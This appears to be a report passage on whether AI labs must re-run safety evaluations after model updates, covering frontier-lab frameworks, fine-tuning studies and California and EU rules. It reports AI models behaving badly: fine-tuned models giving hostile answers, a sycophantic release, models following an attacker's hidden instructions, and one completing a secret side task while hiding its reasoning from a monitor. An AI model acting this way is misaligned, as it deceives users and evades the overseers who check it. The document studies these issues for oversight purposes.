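Companies have good reasons to think this often holds. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, so an update that starts from the same pre-trained model will rarely add much knowledge of, say, virology, which keeps d small. The models of 2024 also seem to have been far below the thresholds. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team acknowledged that its tests had substantially underestimated the models, but said the models were far enough below the thresholds that they were unlikely to cross them.

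GPT-4o's results on autonomous tasks illustrate a wide margin. The model failed all 100 trials. If each trial had the same chance of success, p, then a run of 100 failures would have a probability of at least 5% only if

(1 − p)^100 ≥ 0.05,

which means that p was at most about 3%. An update would have had to improve the model enormously to make it reliable at these tasks. The trials covered only a few kinds of task, however, so the calculation says little about tasks OpenAI didn't try.

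This argument's weakness is that s is hard to measure. A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability, but one that fails may lack it, or the tester may not have found the right prompt or software. METR's researchers found that o1-preview performed much better as an agent after only a few days of adjusting the setup. Test scores are therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum estimate of ability, and a company that wants to rely on s being low needs a maximum.

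One solution is to give testers an advantage over ordinary users. They can work with a model that hasn't been trained to refuse, as OpenAI's testers did in the GPT-4o biology study, or fine-tune it a little for the dangerous task. If the model still falls well short of the threshold for concern, a later update is less likely to take it there unexpectedly. Anthropic's 2024 policy partly adopted this approach by requiring a comprehensive assessment to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold even with foreseeable improvements in widely accessible post-training techniques.

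The value of d can also be larger than it looks. Cyberattacks and automated AI research require coding and working as an agent, and these abilities depend heavily on post-training. An unchanged pre-trained model is therefore much better evidence about a new version's biological knowledge than about its hacking ability.

Companies also run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether an update has made anything worse. Passing them can justify keeping the old results of evaluations that weren't repeated. OpenAI has said that its updates must pass safety evaluations before release. If a company doesn't publish its regression tests, outsiders have to trust both the scores and the choice of tests. OpenAI's choice was inadequate in April 2025, when it released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o after tests that did not measure sycophancy.

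### Why refusals need fresh tests

Post-training determines much of a model's behavior, so an unchanged pre-trained model is weak evidence that a new checkpoint will behave like the old one. Even a small amount of training can have broad effects. In a 2025 paper, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave answers hostile to human interests about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

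The researchers also trained a comparison model on similar flawed code, but in these examples the users said they wanted it for a computer security class. That model showed almost no such hostility, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. The change seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the model's intentions, which a company could easily miss when checking whether new training data is safe.

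Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on a widely used dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from about 5% to about 30%.

Neither experiment reproduces a company's update, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google include safety training in post-training, while the researchers mostly trained on a single kind of data. The experiments show that a little training can sharply change a model's behavior, but not how often this happens in commercial releases. The companies' own comparisons are better evidence of that. For example, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to refuse three times as many toxic prompts as its predecessor.

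GPT-5 changed even more, in the other direction. In October 2025 OpenAI published an addendum to its GPT-5 system card that compared two dated checkpoints, `gpt-5-aug-15` and `gpt-5-oct-3`. The company had trained the newer one to respond better to people in distress. It reported how often each version behaved as OpenAI wanted in difficult conversations:

| Subject | Previous GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
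| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health emergencies, such as psychosis or mania | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI chose hard cases for these tests, so the old version's 73% failure rate does not apply to mental health conversations in general. Still, anyone who applied the August result to the October model would have badly misjudged it. The addendum also filled two gaps in OpenAI's earlier handling of GPT-4o. It identified the checkpoints by date, and it covered emotional reliance, for which the company had no release test in April 2025.

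Anthropic now treats abilities and conduct differently in its published summaries, although its examples involve separate models, not updates to one model. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not reach its higher thresholds for biological and chemical weapons or autonomy, because the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached them. Sonnet scored slightly lower than Opus on Anthropic's index of general ability (167.93 against 169.12). Anthropic used similar reasoning for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, and used only automated tests to assess its knowledge of biological and chemical weapons.

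For conduct, Anthropic published fresh results for each model. They show why it couldn't have inferred Haiku's conduct from its lower ability:

| Test | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused harmful coding requests | 84.3% | 81.0% |
| Refused harmful tasks on a computer | 82.6% | 79.5% |
| Followed an attacker's hidden instructions within 15 attempts | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| Completed a secret side task, with its reasoning hidden from the monitor | 6% | 49% |

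The weaker model was safer on three of these tests and less safe on the other. Even in ability, a model that is weaker overall can do better on a particular task. Haiku 5.5 did better than two stronger models at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, which was one part of a biology test. Anthropic considered this advantage too narrow to change its conclusion, because Haiku struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences.

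The difference between a model's abilities and its behavior matters more as models become more dangerous. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. If a model can't help with an attack, a change in its refusals doesn't make the attack more likely. Once it can help, the company has to rely on refusals, filters and monitoring, and an update that weakens any of them can raise the risk even if the model's abilities stay the same.

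OpenAI reached that point in cybersecurity in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra was its first model to meet the framework's "Critical" threshold, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Even if an update to Astra did not increase its hacking ability, OpenAI would need to know that the safeguards still work.

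### What the companies' rules require now

Google has moved furthest towards a specific rule for updated checkpoints. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, the company treats checkpoints as versions of the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. It does a full assessment of dangerous abilities before the first external release, with an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, it repeats the assessment if both of these are true:

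- the version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance";
- Google believes the increase could seriously weaken its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

To decide whether a new checkpoint needs a new safety evaluation, Google compares it with the last one that had a full assessment, usually after each post-training run. It looks at where the new checkpoint came from, its size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its general benchmark scores. It may also run a lighter version of its tests for dangerous abilities.

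Under this rule, Google would probably have made much the same decision about the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as it did at the time. That version's coding scores had clearly risen, which could count as a material increase. The increase could have weakened Google's case in cybersecurity, where the March version had crossed an alert threshold, but would hardly have weakened its case in biology.

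The rule is much clearer than "regularly", though Google still decides what is "material". The rule also concerns abilities, so a version that is no more capable but refuses less would not meet the first condition. For models that have reached a danger threshold, Google separately reviews whether their safeguards still keep the risk acceptable. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) accordingly covers safeguards and monitoring after launch in addition to the tests of dangerous abilities.

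OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) separates Capabilities Reports, which assess whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, from Safeguards Reports, which cover its protections. An update could make the conclusions of a model's Safeguards Report out of date while those of its Capabilities Report still hold.

The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers that OpenAI tests for under the framework. Persuasion was the only category in which GPT-4o had reached even borderline medium risk. The revision came the week before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o, so the framework no longer called for a new persuasion study of that version.

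By August 2026, OpenAI was planning another revision of its safety framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the rewrite came after Astra neared the Critical threshold, and that the company's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%.

Anthropic still assesses its models' dangerous abilities before releasing them, and it published separate conclusions for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it also publishes Risk Reports, which describe the risks of its models at the time of publication and the measures against them. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says a developer might write one analysis for "a broad category of models" instead of a new one for each release. This resembles Google's "once per model family", and Bankston's objection also applies. A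 shared analysis can work for an update if the company also explains why the new checkpoint belongs in the category.

### The law in California and the European code

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including those used in later fine-tuning.

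The law largely lets companies define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a modification is big enough to need a new report, and routine updates below that threshold don't need one. Readers can therefore hold a company to its own definition, but two companies could treat the same kind of update differently.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which dates from July 2025. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must update their safety report on a model when they have reason to believe that something has seriously undermined their case for accepting its risks. Further post-training that materially changes the model's abilities is one example. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it must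 finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model in the EU.

Google's 2026 rule closely follows both the California and European texts. Google asks whether an update is a "substantial modification", nearly California's phrase, and whether the update undermines the company's case for accepting the risk, which is the European test. Google probably wrote the rule so that one internal decision would satisfy both.

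The EU's requirement to finish the assessment before release is stricter than anything in the three frameworks of 2023 to 2025. It might not have given the public more information, because companies send these reports to the EU's AI Office and have to publish at most a summary. California requires publication, but only for modifications that the company considers substantial.
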